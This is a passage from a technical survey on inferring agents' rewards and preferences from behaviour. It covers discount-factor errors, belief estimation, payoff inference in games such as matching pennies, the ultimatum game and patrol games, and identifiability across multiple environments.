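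The mistake of 0.01 in the discount factor has the same effect as a penalty of 0.01 × 100 = 1 for each step that ends in Y, and the agent preferred the better button by only 0.9. If Y had a larger value, an even smaller mistake would produce the same penalty. Skalse and Abate prove more generally that if the agent's actions have any effect on what happens next, and potential shaping does not change her behaviour, then no error in the discount factor is small enough to guarantee a distance below 0.5. They describe 0.5 as very large. Estimates of people's discount factors vary by far more than 0.01.

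Their result for errors in the transition probabilities is just as strong, because S'-redistribution causes the same problem here as in the rainy season example. An observer who assumes rational expectations makes this kind of error if people have false beliefs about the effects of their actions.

A tiny change in the observed policy can reverse the inferred preferences. Suppose a woman choosing between tea and coffee picks tea 50.1 per cent of the time. With λ = 1, tea is better for her by 0.004. If the observer's estimate is 49.9 per cent, he infers that coffee is better by 0.004. He could easily make this mistake, since the sampling error is still half a percentage point after ten thousand choices. Skalse and Abate's measure puts the two reward functions at the maximum distance of 1, because it rescales them to the same length before comparing them. But a helper who brought her coffee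 would leave her only 0.004 worse off. Skalse and Abate prove that no planner whose policies change smoothly with the reward can guarantee a distance below 1 when the policy is slightly off, and part of the reason is that their measure ignores how strong a preference is.

Small errors in the assumed choice rule can also hide how much is at stake. Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road at the wrong moment one time in a thousand, through inattention, whatever the danger. An observer who assumes she is soft-optimal with λ = 1 infers that stepping out at that moment has a utility log 999, or about 6.9, lower than waiting. He would infer the same difference for a quiet lane and a motorway, so he can't tell how much she wants to stay alive, even though his model of her behaviour is almost exactly right.

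Like the earlier theorem about new transition probabilities, these results concern only the worst case. In the example with the buttons, an observer who knew that Y was worth at most 90 more than X would have been safe from an error of 0.01. Skalse and Abate suggest limiting the candidate reward functions in this way, but point out that the true one has to be among those that remain. In experiments, Chan and colleagues (2021) found that wrong models of the agent can lead to large errors in the inferred reward, and that the errors shrink as the models improve. A better model of human choice is therefore useful even though it doesn't guarantee that the inferred reward will be accurate.

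### Inferring preferences and beliefs together

Some researchers now try to estimate an agent's beliefs instead of assuming them. The behaviour of the agent with two buttons reveals only two probabilities, but there are nine numbers to find if her rewards, her discount factor and her beliefs about where each button leads are all unknown. Rawat and Rust explain that researchers therefore have to fix something in advance, and the studies they survey fix different things.

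Anderson, Rosen, Rust and Wong (2025) studied professional tennis players and fixed the reward by assuming that a server gets 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. By also restricting the form of the players' beliefs, they could estimate how each server thought the direction of a serve affected the chance of winning. They concluded that the servers played suboptimally because their beliefs were distorted.

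In cognitive science, Chris Baker and colleagues (2017) model an observer who infers other people's beliefs and desires together, by treating them as planners who may be wrong about the world. Hoiles and colleagues (2020) assume that attention takes effort. The agent first decides how closely to look at her situation and then acts on what she notices, and the researchers estimate both her rewards and the effort of attention. In this model, a person may miss a good option because looking closely wasn't worth the effort. Models of this kind still assume the agent does her best with what she believes or notices, which excludes the coffee-lover's negative from the start.

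According to Rawat and Rust, there has been relatively little work on inferring the rewards of people who can't optimise perfectly, or on telling whether their mistakes come from false beliefs or from an inability to work out the best action. Tennis is unusually favourable for this because nearly everyone agrees on what the players want. If some players also wanted to avoid the embarrassment of a double fault, the same serves would imply different beliefs.

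## Inferring other players' payoffs in games

A tennis player's best serve depends on where the receiver expects the ball, and the receiver's best position depends on where the server aims. Economists call a situation like this a *game*. Each player follows a *strategy*, the game theorist's word for a policy, and her *payoff* is the utility she gets from all the players' moves. The other players are part of her environment, but unlike the weather, they want things too and may be trying to work out what she wants.

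### Learning to forecast the other players

Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, studied players who repeat the same game endlessly. Each player knows her own payoffs but need not know anyone else's. She starts with beliefs about the others' strategies, updates them by Bayes' rule, and chooses the strategy that maximises her own expected utility. If every player's beliefs are compatible with the strategies the others actually follow, they eventually predict one another's play accurately. Their play then comes to resemble a *Nash equilibrium*, in which each player's strategy is a best reply to the others'.

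"Compatible" here means absolute continuity, the condition in the Blackwell–Dubins theorem on merging forecasts. It is enough for a player's prior to give any positive probability to the exact strategies the others are using.

Suppose Anna and Ben own neighbouring cafés, and each week each of them chooses a high or a low price. If both choose high, each gets 2. If both choose low, each gets 1. If only one chooses low, that café gets 3 and the other gets 0. The discount factor is 0.9 a week. Anna thinks Ben may be too proud of his coffee ever to charge a low price (probability 0.3), may charge a high price until she undercuts him and a low one from then on (0.5), or may always charge a low price (0.2).

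Anna and Ben both start with a high price. Ben's choice rules out the last possibility and leaves a probability of 0.375 for the proud Ben and 0.625 for the retaliating Ben. From then on, Anna forecasts a high price with certainty and is right every week. But the two Bens behave identically as long as she doesn't undercut them, so these probabilities don't change.

Anna has no reason to find out more about what Ben wants. Keeping her price high for ever is worth 2 + 1.8 + 1.62 + … = 20. Undercutting a proud Ben for ever would be worth 30. Undercutting a retaliating Ben would bring 3 in the first week and 1 in each later week, which is worth 12 after discounting. Her expected value from undercutting is therefore (0.375 × 30) + (0.625 × 12) = 18.75, which is less than 20, so she never tries it. If Ben is in fact proud, she gives up 10 by not knowing what he wants, even though her forecasts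 are perfect.

### Beliefs about moves that nobody makes

Fudenberg and Levine (1993), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, call a situation like Anna's a *self-confirming equilibrium*. In a Nash equilibrium, each player does what is best given her beliefs, and her beliefs about the others' strategies are exactly right. In a self-confirming equilibrium, she still does what is best given her beliefs, but they only have to be right about what happens when everyone plays as they do now. She can be wrong about how the others would respond to a move she never makes, and different players can be wrong in different ways. If players see only the moves that people make, nothing they observe will contradict these mistaken beliefs.

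Knowing the others' payoffs would rule out some of these mistakes. Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine (1999), in *Payoff Information and Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, discuss a game in which the first player can either end the game or hand the move to the second. The second player has threatened to hurt the first if he gets the move. If the first player believes the threat, she ends the game and never tests it. If she knew that carrying out the threat would hurt him too, she would expect him to back down and would hand him the move.

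They also discuss a game with three players, which we can tell as a story. Carla and David are business partners, and either of them can end the partnership. If one does, an arbitrator will award the assets to one of them without knowing who ended it. Both stay because each thinks the arbitrator would favour the other. They can't both be right, but the arbitrator never rules as long as they both stay.

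If the partners knew the arbitrator's payoffs, and he preferred the same award whichever partner had left, they would have to agree about how he would rule, and the partner he favoured would leave. If his preference depended on who had left, they could still disagree, because they might expect him to suspect different people.

Dekel and colleagues therefore propose a stricter equilibrium, in which players use what they know about one another's payoffs. Each player assumes that the others will do what is best for them, including in situations that haven't come up yet. She drops this assumption about anyone who makes a move she didn't expect, because the move suggests that she was wrong about that person's payoffs.

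This helps only if the players already have some information about payoffs. Anna could rule out one of the two Bens if she knew how he felt about discounts, but she can't learn that from his prices until she undercuts him. Even in the laboratory, where experimenters often tell participants exactly how much money the others stand to win, participants may not know each other's payoffs. As Dekel and colleagues point out, there is evidence that a substantial fraction of participants also care about things other than money.

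### Matching pennies

Even when players try every move regularly, a record of play can leave a payoff completely unknown. In *matching pennies*, two players each show one side of a coin. Row wants the coins to match and Column wants them to differ. In this version, Row gets x for two heads, where x can be any positive number (Row's payoff comes first in each cell):

| | Column shows heads | Column shows tails |
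|---|---|---|
| **Row shows heads** | x, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Row shows tails** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

If Row always showed the same side, Column would always show the other, and Row would then want to switch. So in equilibrium both players randomise, and a player is willing to randomise only if her two moves are equally good.

If Row shows heads with probability p, Column's expected payoff is 1 − p from showing heads and p from showing tails. These are equal when p = 1/2. If Column shows heads with probability q, Row's expected payoff is xq from showing heads and 1 − q from showing tails. These are equal when q = 1/(1 + x).

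So Row shows heads half the time whatever x is. An observer who watched only Row could not learn whether two heads are worth 1 or 9 to her, however many rounds they recorded. The difference would matter to anyone who wanted to sell her a guaranteed pair of heads. Her average payoff in equilibrium is x/(1 + x), so she would give up at most 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for the guarantee if x is 1, and at most 9 − 0.9 = 8.1 if x is 9.

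Column's play does depend on x. If the players are in equilibrium and Column shows heads a quarter of the time, x must be 3. But if Column has misjudged Row's payoff and Row hasn't yet exploited the mistake, the observer learns only what Column thinks x is.

Row's own play becomes informative if she is soft-optimal. Here are the probabilities of heads for fully optimal players and for soft-optimal players with λ = 1:

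| x | Row, optimal | Column, optimal | Row, soft-optimal | Column, soft-optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 50% | 25% | 66% | 42% |
| 9 | 50% | 10% | 89% | 31% |

An observer who saw Row show heads 66 per cent of the time and knew that λ was 1 could infer that x = 3. If he didn't know Row's λ, he could also explain the same record with λ = 2 and x = 4.6.

He may not even be able to tell whether the players are opponents. Suppose each shows heads half the time, independently of the other. Players in matching pennies with x = 1 would do this, but it is also an equilibrium for two partners who both get 1 whenever the coins match, since neither can do better than toss a coin if the other does. Partners would do better to agree on heads, but the record doesn't rule out partners who failed to agree. Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic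 Games*, cite a general result by Freihaut and Ramponi, who found that the rewards compatible with expert play sometimes leave open whether a game is cooperative or competitive.

Matching pennies also shows that Kalai and Lehrer's condition on priors can be hard to meet. Suppose each player's payoffs include a small random amount that only she knows, and that players care only about the current round. Then a player's two moves will almost certainly never be equally good given her beliefs, so she never randomises, and her payoffs and beliefs determine her next move. If both players could forecast each other's moves, one would see that she was about to lose and would switch. So they can't both learn to forecast each other, however long they play, and at least one of their priors must violate the condition.

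### Why a responder rejects an unfair offer

In the *ultimatum game*, a proposer offers a responder a share of a fixed pot of money. If the responder accepts, they divide the pot that way, and if she rejects, neither gets anything. A responder who cared only about her payout from this game would accept any offer above zero. In experiments, however, responders often reject unfair offers, and proposers often offer something much closer to half.

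In Clifton's model of resentment and reputation, the pot is 1 and the responder considers any offer s below 0.4 unfair. Accepting an unfair offer gives her s − F, where F is how much she dislikes being treated unfairly. Rejecting it gives her I, what she expects to gain in later games. She therefore accepts an unfair offer only if s exceeds F + I. She always accepts a fair offer, because accepting gives her s and rejecting gives her nothing.

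Clifton compares two responders whose F and I both add up to 0.2:

| | F | I | Lowest offer accepted if she may play again | Lowest offer accepted in a single game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resents unfairness | 0.15 | 0.05 | just over 0.2 | just over 0.15 |
| Protects her reputation | 0.05 | 0.15 | just over 0.2 | just over 0.05 |

As long as she may play again, the two accept and reject the same offers. It wouldn't help if the responder were soft-optimal. Her mistakes would reveal the difference in utility between accepting and rejecting, but that difference is s − (F + I), which again depends on F and I only through their sum.

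Now suppose a proposer has watched any number of these games and meets the responder in a game that both know will not be repeated or affect her reputation. Only F matters now. The proposer believes with probability m that she is the type who protects her reputation. If he offers just over 0.15, either type would accept, and he keeps about 0.85. If he offers just over 0.05, only the type who protects her reputation would accept, so he gets about 0.95m on average. The lower offer is better for him if 0.95m is greater than 0.85, so when m is above about 0.895.

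Clifton plots the proposer's expected payoff for m = 0.5 and m = 0.9. At 0.5, the low offer is worth 0.475 on average and the proposer makes the higher one. At 0.9, the low offer is worth 0.855, so he makes it. If the responder in fact resents unfairness, she rejects it and both go home with nothing. He has risked 0.85 for an expected gain of 0.005. (Two sentences near the end of Clifton's post swap the words "proposer" and "responder". The model makes sense only with the roles as given here.)

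The proposer has used Bayes' rule correctly and averaged over both explanations. His mistake, if it is one, is his prior of 0.9, and no number of earlier games could have corrected it. Clifton suggests choosing priors about other players carefully and making sure that agents can reason about all the models that fit the data. The second suggestion would help a proposer who had considered only one explanation, but it would not help this proposer, who considered both.

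The more cautious proposer doesn't learn anything from his offer either, because both responders accept it. He could test the responder by offering just over 0.05. With m = 0.5, this lowers his expected payoff from 0.85 to 0.475, a loss of 0.375. If she accepts, he can keep 0.1 more in each later game with someone like her, so his expected gain is 0.05 a game. The test is therefore worth making if he expects at least eight more one-off games with responders who all have the same F.

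Real players can have many more than two explanations for one another's behaviour. Clifton mentions *k-level* models, in which a player may respond to the others' simplest behaviour, or to how they would respond to hers, and so on for k steps. Each level adds a possible explanation, and with three or more players, each must also consider what the others believe about one another. The explanation based on reputation already involves a short chain of such reasoning, because the proposer has to consider what the responder expects later proposers to do after they see her reject an offer.

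### Players who hide what they want

A player in a game may have a good reason to hide their motives, whereas the woman who walks to the café isn't trying to hide hers. Clifton points out that players sometimes deliberately act so that others can't identify their private information. Economists call it *pooling* when players with different payoffs all make the same moves in equilibrium.

We can see how this works in a simplified ultimatum game. A responder meets two proposers in turn, and the second sees what happened in the first game. Each proposer can offer either 0.1 or 0.4. A tough responder dislikes unfair offers so much that she rejects 0.1 even when she has no reputation to protect. A relaxed responder cares only about money. The proposers think the two types are equally likely.

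If the relaxed responder accepts 0.1 in the first game, the second proposer knows that she isn't tough and offers her 0.1 again, for a total of 0.2. If she rejects it, as a tough responder would, the second proposer still thinks the types are equally likely. Offering 0.1 would bring him 0.9 half the time, or 0.45 on average, while offering 0.4 would bring him 0.6 for certain, so he offers 0.4. The relaxed responder is therefore better off pretending to be tough, because she gets 0.4 in total instead of 0.2.

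The first proposer can work this out, so he offers 0.4 too, and both types accept. The record contains two fair offers and two acceptances whichever type she is, so neither proposer learns anything about her. She never has to turn down money to keep up the pretence.

The pretence works because the proposers think she is fairly likely to be tough. If they thought the probability was below one third, the second proposer would offer 0.1 even after a rejection that both types would make. A relaxed responder would then gain nothing by always rejecting low offers.

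An observer who didn't know about her incentive to conceal would probably misread a rejection in the first game. He would assume she had considered only the 0.1 she was offered and conclude that she resented unfairness. This kind of error can matter far more outside a laboratory. Clifton gives the example of mistaking a serious threat to launch nuclear weapons for a bluff, and he is also concerned about similar mistakes between AI systems.

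### Choosing moves that draw out the answer

An observer who is also a player can choose moves that make the others reveal more about their payoffs. Bergerault and colleagues study this in a *Stackelberg game*, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower then responds. If the leader randomises, the follower knows the probabilities but not the move. The follower is soft-optimal. The leader wants to know the follower's reward function so that she can choose her own strategy well.

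The leader doesn't need to identify the follower's reward function exactly if every reward function that fits the data leads her to a strategy that is nearly the best one against the real follower. Bergerault and colleagues call this condition *strategic identifiability*. They measure the leader's loss as the difference between her payoff from her best strategy and her payoff from the strategy she computes using the inferred reward function.

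If the leader always uses the same strategy, she learns only how good each of the follower's moves is on average against that strategy. Lemma 2 of *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* shows that this can leave a loss that no amount of data will remove. The proof uses a game in which each player has two moves.

To illustrate, suppose a ranger commits to a mix of jeep and foot patrols. Poachers know the mix but not which patrol is out today. The ranger gets 1 for each day the poachers stay at home, and staying at home is worth 0 to the poachers. If they fear jeeps, going out is worth −0.5 to them on a jeep day and 0.5 on a foot day. If they fear foot patrols, these two values are swapped.

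Suppose the ranger has always split her days equally between the two patrols. Going out is then worth 0 on average to either kind of poacher, so with λ = 1 both kinds go out half the time. Fifty years of records would not show which kind she faces. Always using the jeep would keep the poachers at home 62 per cent of the time if they fear jeeps, but only 38 per cent if they fear foot patrols. Whichever kind they are, she loses 0.12 a day by keeping equal shares and 0.24 by guessing wrong, compared with always using the right patrol.

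A ranger who used the jeep on 60 per cent of days would eventually distinguish these two kinds of poacher, but not some other pair. By the lemma, for any fixed strategy in this game, some pair of followers respond to it identically but call for different strategies from the leader. With λ = 1, no method that uses only those responses can guarantee a loss of 0.077 or less with a probability above one half. In some other games, a fixed strategy may reveal all that the leader needs.

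Changing the strategy can greatly affect how fast the ranger learns. If she used the jeep 60 per cent of the time, she would need about 600 days on average to move from even odds to odds of 20 to 1. If she used it every day, she would need about 25.

Bergerault and colleagues propose an algorithm that chooses informative strategies. After each response, it finds the reward function that makes all the responses so far most probable. It then calculates which strategy would reveal most about the still-uncertain parts of that function, and tries that strategy next. After K responses, the leader's loss is, with high probability, at most proportional to 1/√K, ignoring logarithmic factors, so halving this bound takes about four times as many responses.

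No method can improve on that rate in every game. The proof uses a game in which the leader has at least 32 moves, and only one of them affects the follower's preferences, slightly. The leader doesn't know which move it is, so she has to divide her K trials among all of them. Whatever method she uses, her average loss against some follower is at least a fixed multiple of 1/√K.

The guarantee holds only if the leader knows how random the follower's choices are, and if the follower's reward is a weighted sum of features that the leader also knows. The leader must also first collect data, for a period that can grow exponentially with how strongly rewards drive the follower's choices. The guarantee covers only single moves, not sequences in which the leader's actions change the follower's situation.

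Bergerault and colleagues tested the algorithm on a simulation of Lobéké National Park in Cameroon. Other researchers had built the simulation from recorded elephant movements. The leader chooses among 23 patrol schedules, and poachers choose among 23 places to hunt. Places with more animals are worth more to the poachers, but a place loses two-thirds of its value if the patrol covers it completely.

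They compared the algorithm with two simpler kinds of method. Some used random patrols, either the same one throughout or a new one each time. Others learned by observing how poachers responded to a fixed expert, a leader who was already playing well. In the training task, where the patrols aimed only to thwart the poachers, the new algorithm did about as well as the best fixed-expert method, even though it had no expert to learn from.

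The new algorithm's advantage was clearer when the researchers gave the patrols ten new sets of priorities about which places to protect and allowed no further observation of the poachers. On average, patrols planned with the rewards it inferred did better than those planned with the other methods' rewards. A fixed expert's patrols show how poachers respond to one pattern of coverage, but new priorities call for other patterns. But the simulated poachers chose exactly as the algorithm assumes, so the experiment doesn't show how well it would work with real poachers.

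Another experiment shows how a leader can miss the informative move. Only the first of her available moves affects the follower's preferences. Every other move always gives her 0.75. The first gives her 1 if the follower responds correctly, which he does 88 per cent of the time. A leader who thought the follower was indifferent would expect only 0.5 from the first move, so she would always choose another and never discover her mistake, much as Anna never undercuts Ben. The algorithm tried the first move because it was informative and soon learned the follower's reward. Leaders who chose strategies at random learned more slowly, and they fell further behind as the number of uninformative moves increased.

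The measure of loss includes only the loss from the strategy the leader settles on, not what she loses while learning. Losses during learning matter in practice, because a ranger who tests the wrong patrol may lose elephants.

These results also assume that the follower responds honestly to each strategy, without considering how the leader will use the information. Suppose the poachers fear jeeps and know that the ranger will send out the jeep for 25 days and then choose one type of patrol permanently. If they respond honestly, they go out on 38 per cent of those days. If they instead go out on 62 per cent, as poachers who fear foot patrols would, they lose about 0.12 a day, or 3 in all. The ranger will probably conclude that they fear foot patrols and switch to those, which gives the poachers 0.5 a day more than the jeep would. They make up the loss in about a week.

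## Observations that reduce the ambiguity

An observer can learn more about an agent's utility function by watching the agent in more than one environment. In a single environment, the observer learns only about the sum of an action's immediate reward and the value of what follows. If a change in the environment alters what follows but leaves the immediate rewards the same, the observer can separate the two.

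Closing the last street before the café is a simple case. Every trip then ends back at home, where the woman would also be if she had stayed in, so setting out and staying in have the same future and differ only in their immediate rewards. If she is soft-optimal with λ = 1, the logarithm of her odds of setting out equals the reward for the walk minus the reward for staying in. Suppose she sets out 27 per cent of the time and we fix the reward for staying in at zero. The walk is then worth −1. From her ordinary afternoons, we know that the reward for the walk plus 0.4 times the reward for the coffee is 1, so the coffee must be worth 5. If she had set out 73 per cent of the time, the walk would be worth 1 and the coffee nothing.

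### Which ambiguities an experiment can remove

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study an observer who can choose the environments. They call ambiguity *representational* if it would remain after every possible experiment, and *experimental* if the environments tried so far don't distinguish the candidate utility functions but others would. The ambiguity between the coffee-lover and the walker is experimental.

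If an agent is fully optimal and its rewards depend only on the state, two reward functions lead to the same behaviour in every environment exactly when one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. The same condition determines when two utility functions lead to the same choices between lotteries.

An agent that wants nothing is an awkward case, because a constant reward fits any record from any number of environments. Amin and Singh don't require a method to recognise such an agent, because it might happen to behave exactly like one with real preferences. A method that always recognised it would have to misjudge the other agent. (A soft-optimal agent that wanted nothing would take all its actions equally often, so an observer could recognise it.)

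In one example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square x. It may care only about x, or it may also get a smaller reward at a square y and pass through y when that doesn't lengthen the journey. To find out, the experimenter moves the walls. In one new maze, the agent's route shows that y is rewarding too. In another, the agent goes to y instead of x when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4. With a discount factor of 0.8, a reward delayed by seven steps is worth about a fifth as much, so the reward at x must be less than about five times the reward at y.

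An experimenter who can set the transition probabilities needs only a few environments to measure an agent's rewards. To find the best state, she pairs up the states and gives the agent one action that keeps it where it is and another that moves it to the other state in the pair. The agent settles in whichever it prefers. All the pairs fit into one environment, so each experiment halves the number of candidates. She finds the worst state in the same way. For each remaining state, she offers a choice between staying there for ever and a gamble between the best and worst states, then adjusts the odds until the agent is nearly indifferent. The observer in the café measured the utility of tea in the same way, but the experimenter can measure every state at once. With 1,000 states, about 30 environments would fix every reward to within a thousandth of the range from worst to best.

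Most experimenters have to choose from a limited list of environments. Amin and Singh suggest repeatedly picking the one that is guaranteed to rule out the most reward functions, whatever the agent does. They prove that this method rules out nearly as many as the best possible plan, with only a logarithmic factor more experiments. They tested it on simulated mazes of 100 squares, where one square had a reward of 10 and five others had a reward of 1. The experimenter could move only the walls. The method was effective at recovering the rewards.

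### Why two environments can be enough

A soft-optimal agent's behaviour constrains its reward through equations, rather than only the inequalities that an optimal agent's behaviour provides. Cao and colleagues prove (Theorem 2) that observing a soft-optimal agent in two sufficiently different environments identifies its reward up to a constant.

Suppose two reward functions, r₁ and r₂, both explain the agent's policies in both environments. Each gives a reward r(s,a) that depends only on the state and action. In the first environment the two can differ only by potential shaping, so r₁ − r₂ must equal w(s) − γ Σ T(s'|s,a) w(s') for some function w of the state. The second environment has transition probabilities T̃ and discount factor γ̃. There, r₁ − r₂ must have the same form with some other function w̃. The rewards themselves haven't changed, so

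w(s) − γ Σ T(s'|s,a) w(s') = w̃(s) − γ̃ Σ T̃(s'|s,a) w̃(s')

for every state and action. Constant functions can always satisfy these equations. Cao and colleagues call the two environments *value-distinguishing* if every solution has w or w̃ constant. If w is a constant c, then r₁ − r₂ is (1 − γ)c for every state and action, and the two reward functions differ only by a constant. The same reasoning applies if w̃ is constant.

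We can check this condition for the agent with two buttons. The left button switches rooms before the swap, and the right button does so afterwards. With a discount factor of 0.9, the four equations are:

| Room and button | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| X, left | w(X) − 0.9w(Y) | = 0.1w̃(X) |
| Y, left | w(Y) − 0.9w(X) | = 0.1w̃(Y) |
| X, right | 0.1w(X) | = w̃(X) − 0.9w̃(Y) |
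| Y, right | 0.1w(Y) | = w̃(Y) − 0.9w̃(X) |

Let d = w(X) − w(Y) and e = w̃(X) − w̃(Y). Subtracting the equation for Y from the equation for X gives 1.9d = 0.1e for the left button and 0.1d = 1.9e for the right. So e = 19d and d = 19e, which is possible only if both are zero. Therefore w and w̃ are constant, and watching the agent before and after the swap identifies her rewards up to a constant.

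Suppose the observer finds that she chooses the button that leads to Y 71 per cent of the time, both before and after the swap. He writes down the reward formula of Cao and colleagues for each environment and solves the two sets of equations together. He finds that being in Y is worth 1 more than being in X in both environments. The rewards are 0 for either button in X and 1 for either button in Y, plus any constant added to all of them, which is the original reward function r. Under r', which explained her earlier behaviour equally well, she would press the right button in X only about once in 27 million times after the swap, so seeing her do it once would practically rule out r'.

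The observer can also check his assumptions, because he has four probabilities and, apart from the constant, only three rewards to find. He takes the logarithm of her odds of pressing left in each room and adds the two together. The values of the rooms cancel, since the left button leads to different rooms from X and Y. The total is therefore how much more she enjoys pressing left than right, summed over the two rooms, and rewiring the buttons can't change it. In this example it is 0 both before and after the swap. If she had pressed left 80 per cent of the time in both rooms after the swap, it would have risen to about 2.8, and no reward function r(s,a) would have explained both policies.

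### Several agents and uncontrollable events

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn the condition of Cao and colleagues into one that a computer can easily check. They arrange the coefficients of the equations in a matrix, with a row for each combination of state and action and a column for each state in each environment. The *rank* of the matrix is the number of independent equations. With n states, two environments identify the reward up to a constant if and only if the rank is 2n − 1, which is one less than the number of unknowns because a constant always remains free. For the two rooms the rank must be 3, and it is. Three environments need a rank of 3n − 1. The rank was high enough in all 100 randomly generated pairs of environments with 18 states and five actions.

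The data can come from different agents if they have the same reward function. The agents can even face the same transition probabilities, if one is more patient and the effects of their actions vary enough. For example, with the original wiring of the two buttons, an agent with a discount factor of 0.5 would press the better button 62 per cent of the time under r and 99 per cent under r'. Comparing her with the agent whose discount factor is 0.9 would identify the rewards without any rewiring.

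However, no number of environments is enough if part of the state changes independently of the agent's actions and everything else. Rolland and colleagues mention the weather, customer demand and the stock market. If the woman is happier on sunny days, she gets that happiness whether she walks or stays in, so it never affects her choices. This ambiguity doesn't matter to someone who only wants to predict her trips, but it matters to a friend wondering whether to offer her a holiday somewhere sunnier.

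Restricting the possible rewards can also remove this ambiguity. Rolland and colleagues examined a model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity varies for reasons beyond its control. With 400 states, identifying the reward from two environments required a matrix of rank 799, but the actual rank was 552. They then assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of the firm's output, remaining capital and investment. Under this assumption, behaviour in the two environments was enough to identify the three weights exactly. The assumption excluded rewards for high productivity itself, which behaviour could not reveal because the firm does not control its productivity.

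### Enough information for a new environment

A reward function learned from one environment can fail badly in another, as it did when somebody swapped the buttons. But an observer with data from several environments may be able to plan for a new one without identifying the reward function. Rolland and colleagues prove that every reward function compatible with the earlier data gives the right policy in the new environment if and only if watching the agent there would not rule any of them out.

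In one example, an agent moves around a grid while a wind pushes it off course. Because the agent can't control the wind, its reward is never fully identifiable. However, after the agent had been observed under four different wind patterns, observing it under more added no new information, and the reward inferred was good enough to plan for any other pattern. In the investment model, observing the firm in two environments with slightly different volatility was enough to predict its behaviour in a third with at least 15 times as much volatility.

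Demonstrations are often expensive, so it matters which environments the observer chooses. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut et al., 2026) presents a method that first cycles through all the available environments to get a reliable estimate of the reward, then selects the ones that will most reduce the remaining uncertainty. Its guarantee on how well the reward transfers improves with more demonstrations, at a rate that doesn't depend on the number of environments available. In the paper's experiments, the method needed significantly fewer demonstrations to learn a transferable reward.

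### Learning from a single environment

A deadline can have the same effect as a change of environment. Suppose the woman's afternoon has a fixed number of steps, and she doesn't care where she is when it ends. If she sets out on the last step, she has no time left for coffee, so only the walk itself matters. With λ = 1, the coffee-lover then sets out 27 per cent of the time and the walker 73 per cent, as they would if the street were closed. With two steps left, there is time to drink the coffee, and the coffee-lover's rate rises to 71 per cent while the walker's falls to 62 per cent.

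Theorem 4 of Cao and colleagues gives general conditions for this to work. The reward for an action must be the same at every step, and the observer must know how much the agent values finishing in each state. The agent must be able to reach every state from the starting point in the same number of steps, and her possible plans must divide her time among the states in enough different ways. The condition on the number of steps would fail if, for example, both buttons always took the agent to the other room. She would then spend every second step in X whatever she pressed, so her choices couldn't reveal which room she preferred.

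With the original two buttons, watching many two-press rounds that start in X is enough to tell r from r'. Under r only the room matters, so she chooses each button half the time on the last press. Under r', if she is still in X for the last press, she almost always presses left. If rewards could change from one step to the next, having a fixed last press would not help, which is why Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour found that potential shaping remains undetectable even in tasks with a fixed last step.

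An observer with only one environment can also assume that the reward depends only on the state. Two actions in the same state then have the same immediate reward, so the agent can prefer one only because of where it leads. Two states are linked if the agent can choose between them from some state. Cao and colleagues show that when each action has only one possible result, this assumption identifies the reward up to a constant if and only if the links connect all the states, directly or through other states. In the task with two buttons, the agent can choose between X and Y from either room, so an observer who makes this assumption can infer r from the agent's original behaviour alone.

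He would be right about that agent, but only because the assumption excludes r' in advance. Her behaviour is only a weak test of that assumption. If the reward depends only on the room, her preference for the button that puts her in Y should be equally strong in both rooms, but this is also true of an agent with r'. In the café task, the same assumption would lead an observer to conclude that the woman gets 2.5 from the coffee and nothing from the walk, which is wrong for both the coffee-lover and the walker.

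### What can go wrong with a second environment

Two environments can be value-distinguishing and still be too similar to be of much use. Suppose the street stays open, but a little more rain reduces the woman's chance of reaching the café from 0.8 to 0.79. This identifies her rewards in theory, but the observer has to infer the value of coffee from a tiny change in how often she sets out. After watching the coffee-lover make 10,000 choices in each kind of weather, he would estimate that value with a standard error of about 7, when the true value is 5. If the street had been closed for the second 10,000 choices, the standard error would have been about 0.09. Cao and colleagues warn that estimation error is inevitable, so a reliable result depends on equations that don't magnify it.

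Errors in estimated transition probabilities can also make the rank test misleading. An observer who finds that the woman reached the café on 80 per cent of her trips in May and 79 per cent in June may have watched the same environment twice, but the small difference would still make the matrix pass the test. Rolland and colleagues therefore give a stricter test, which requires the matrix to pass by a larger margin than likely estimation errors could produce.

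The rewards must also stay the same when the environment changes. This condition fails for the fair-weather walker, who dislikes walks that don't reach the café and gets nothing from coffee. Her average reward for setting out falls from 1 to −1 when the street closes, so she sets out exactly as often as the coffee-lover before and after the closure. An observer who applied the theorem would conclude that she gets 5 from a cup of coffee, and he couldn't detect the mistake from her behaviour.

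The two women's rewards differ only by potential shaping, so changing the transition probabilities can't separate them, but changing their patience would. If the discount factor rose from 0.5 to 0.6, the coffee-lover would set out 70 per cent of the time, because she would value a coffee one step away more highly. The fair-weather walker would set out only 63 per cent of the time.

The agent also has to know that its environment has changed. If the woman hadn't heard about the closed street, she would keep setting out 64 per cent of the time whichever of the two motives she had. The observer would then infer that she gets about 0.6 from the walk and 1 from the coffee. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies this kind of uncertainty, examining which actions an AI system might take in changed conditions when we don't fully know its model of the world.

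All these results assume that the observer knows the agent's planner. Without that assumption, observing the agent in more environments can't distinguish the coffee-lover from a coffee-hater who always does what is worst for herself.

Researchers have rarely tested inferred rewards against real changes of environment. In *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) reviewed studies of how people choose routes and plan their days. They note that correctly predicting further trips on the same roads doesn't show that a model has recovered travellers' preferences. Testing that requires an intervention, such as a toll or road closure, or simulated travellers whose preferences the researchers know. They found only limited evidence from real interventions or from applying a model to a different network. They also warn that a flexible reward function can absorb errors in the data,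 congestion, and the effects of options a traveller never had.

### Combining kinds of data

An observer with two kinds of data can distinguish any two reward functions that either kind would distinguish alone. If each kind can make distinctions that the other can't, the combination is more informative than either. This is why the woman's choices when the street was open, combined with her choices when it was closed, determined both of her rewards.

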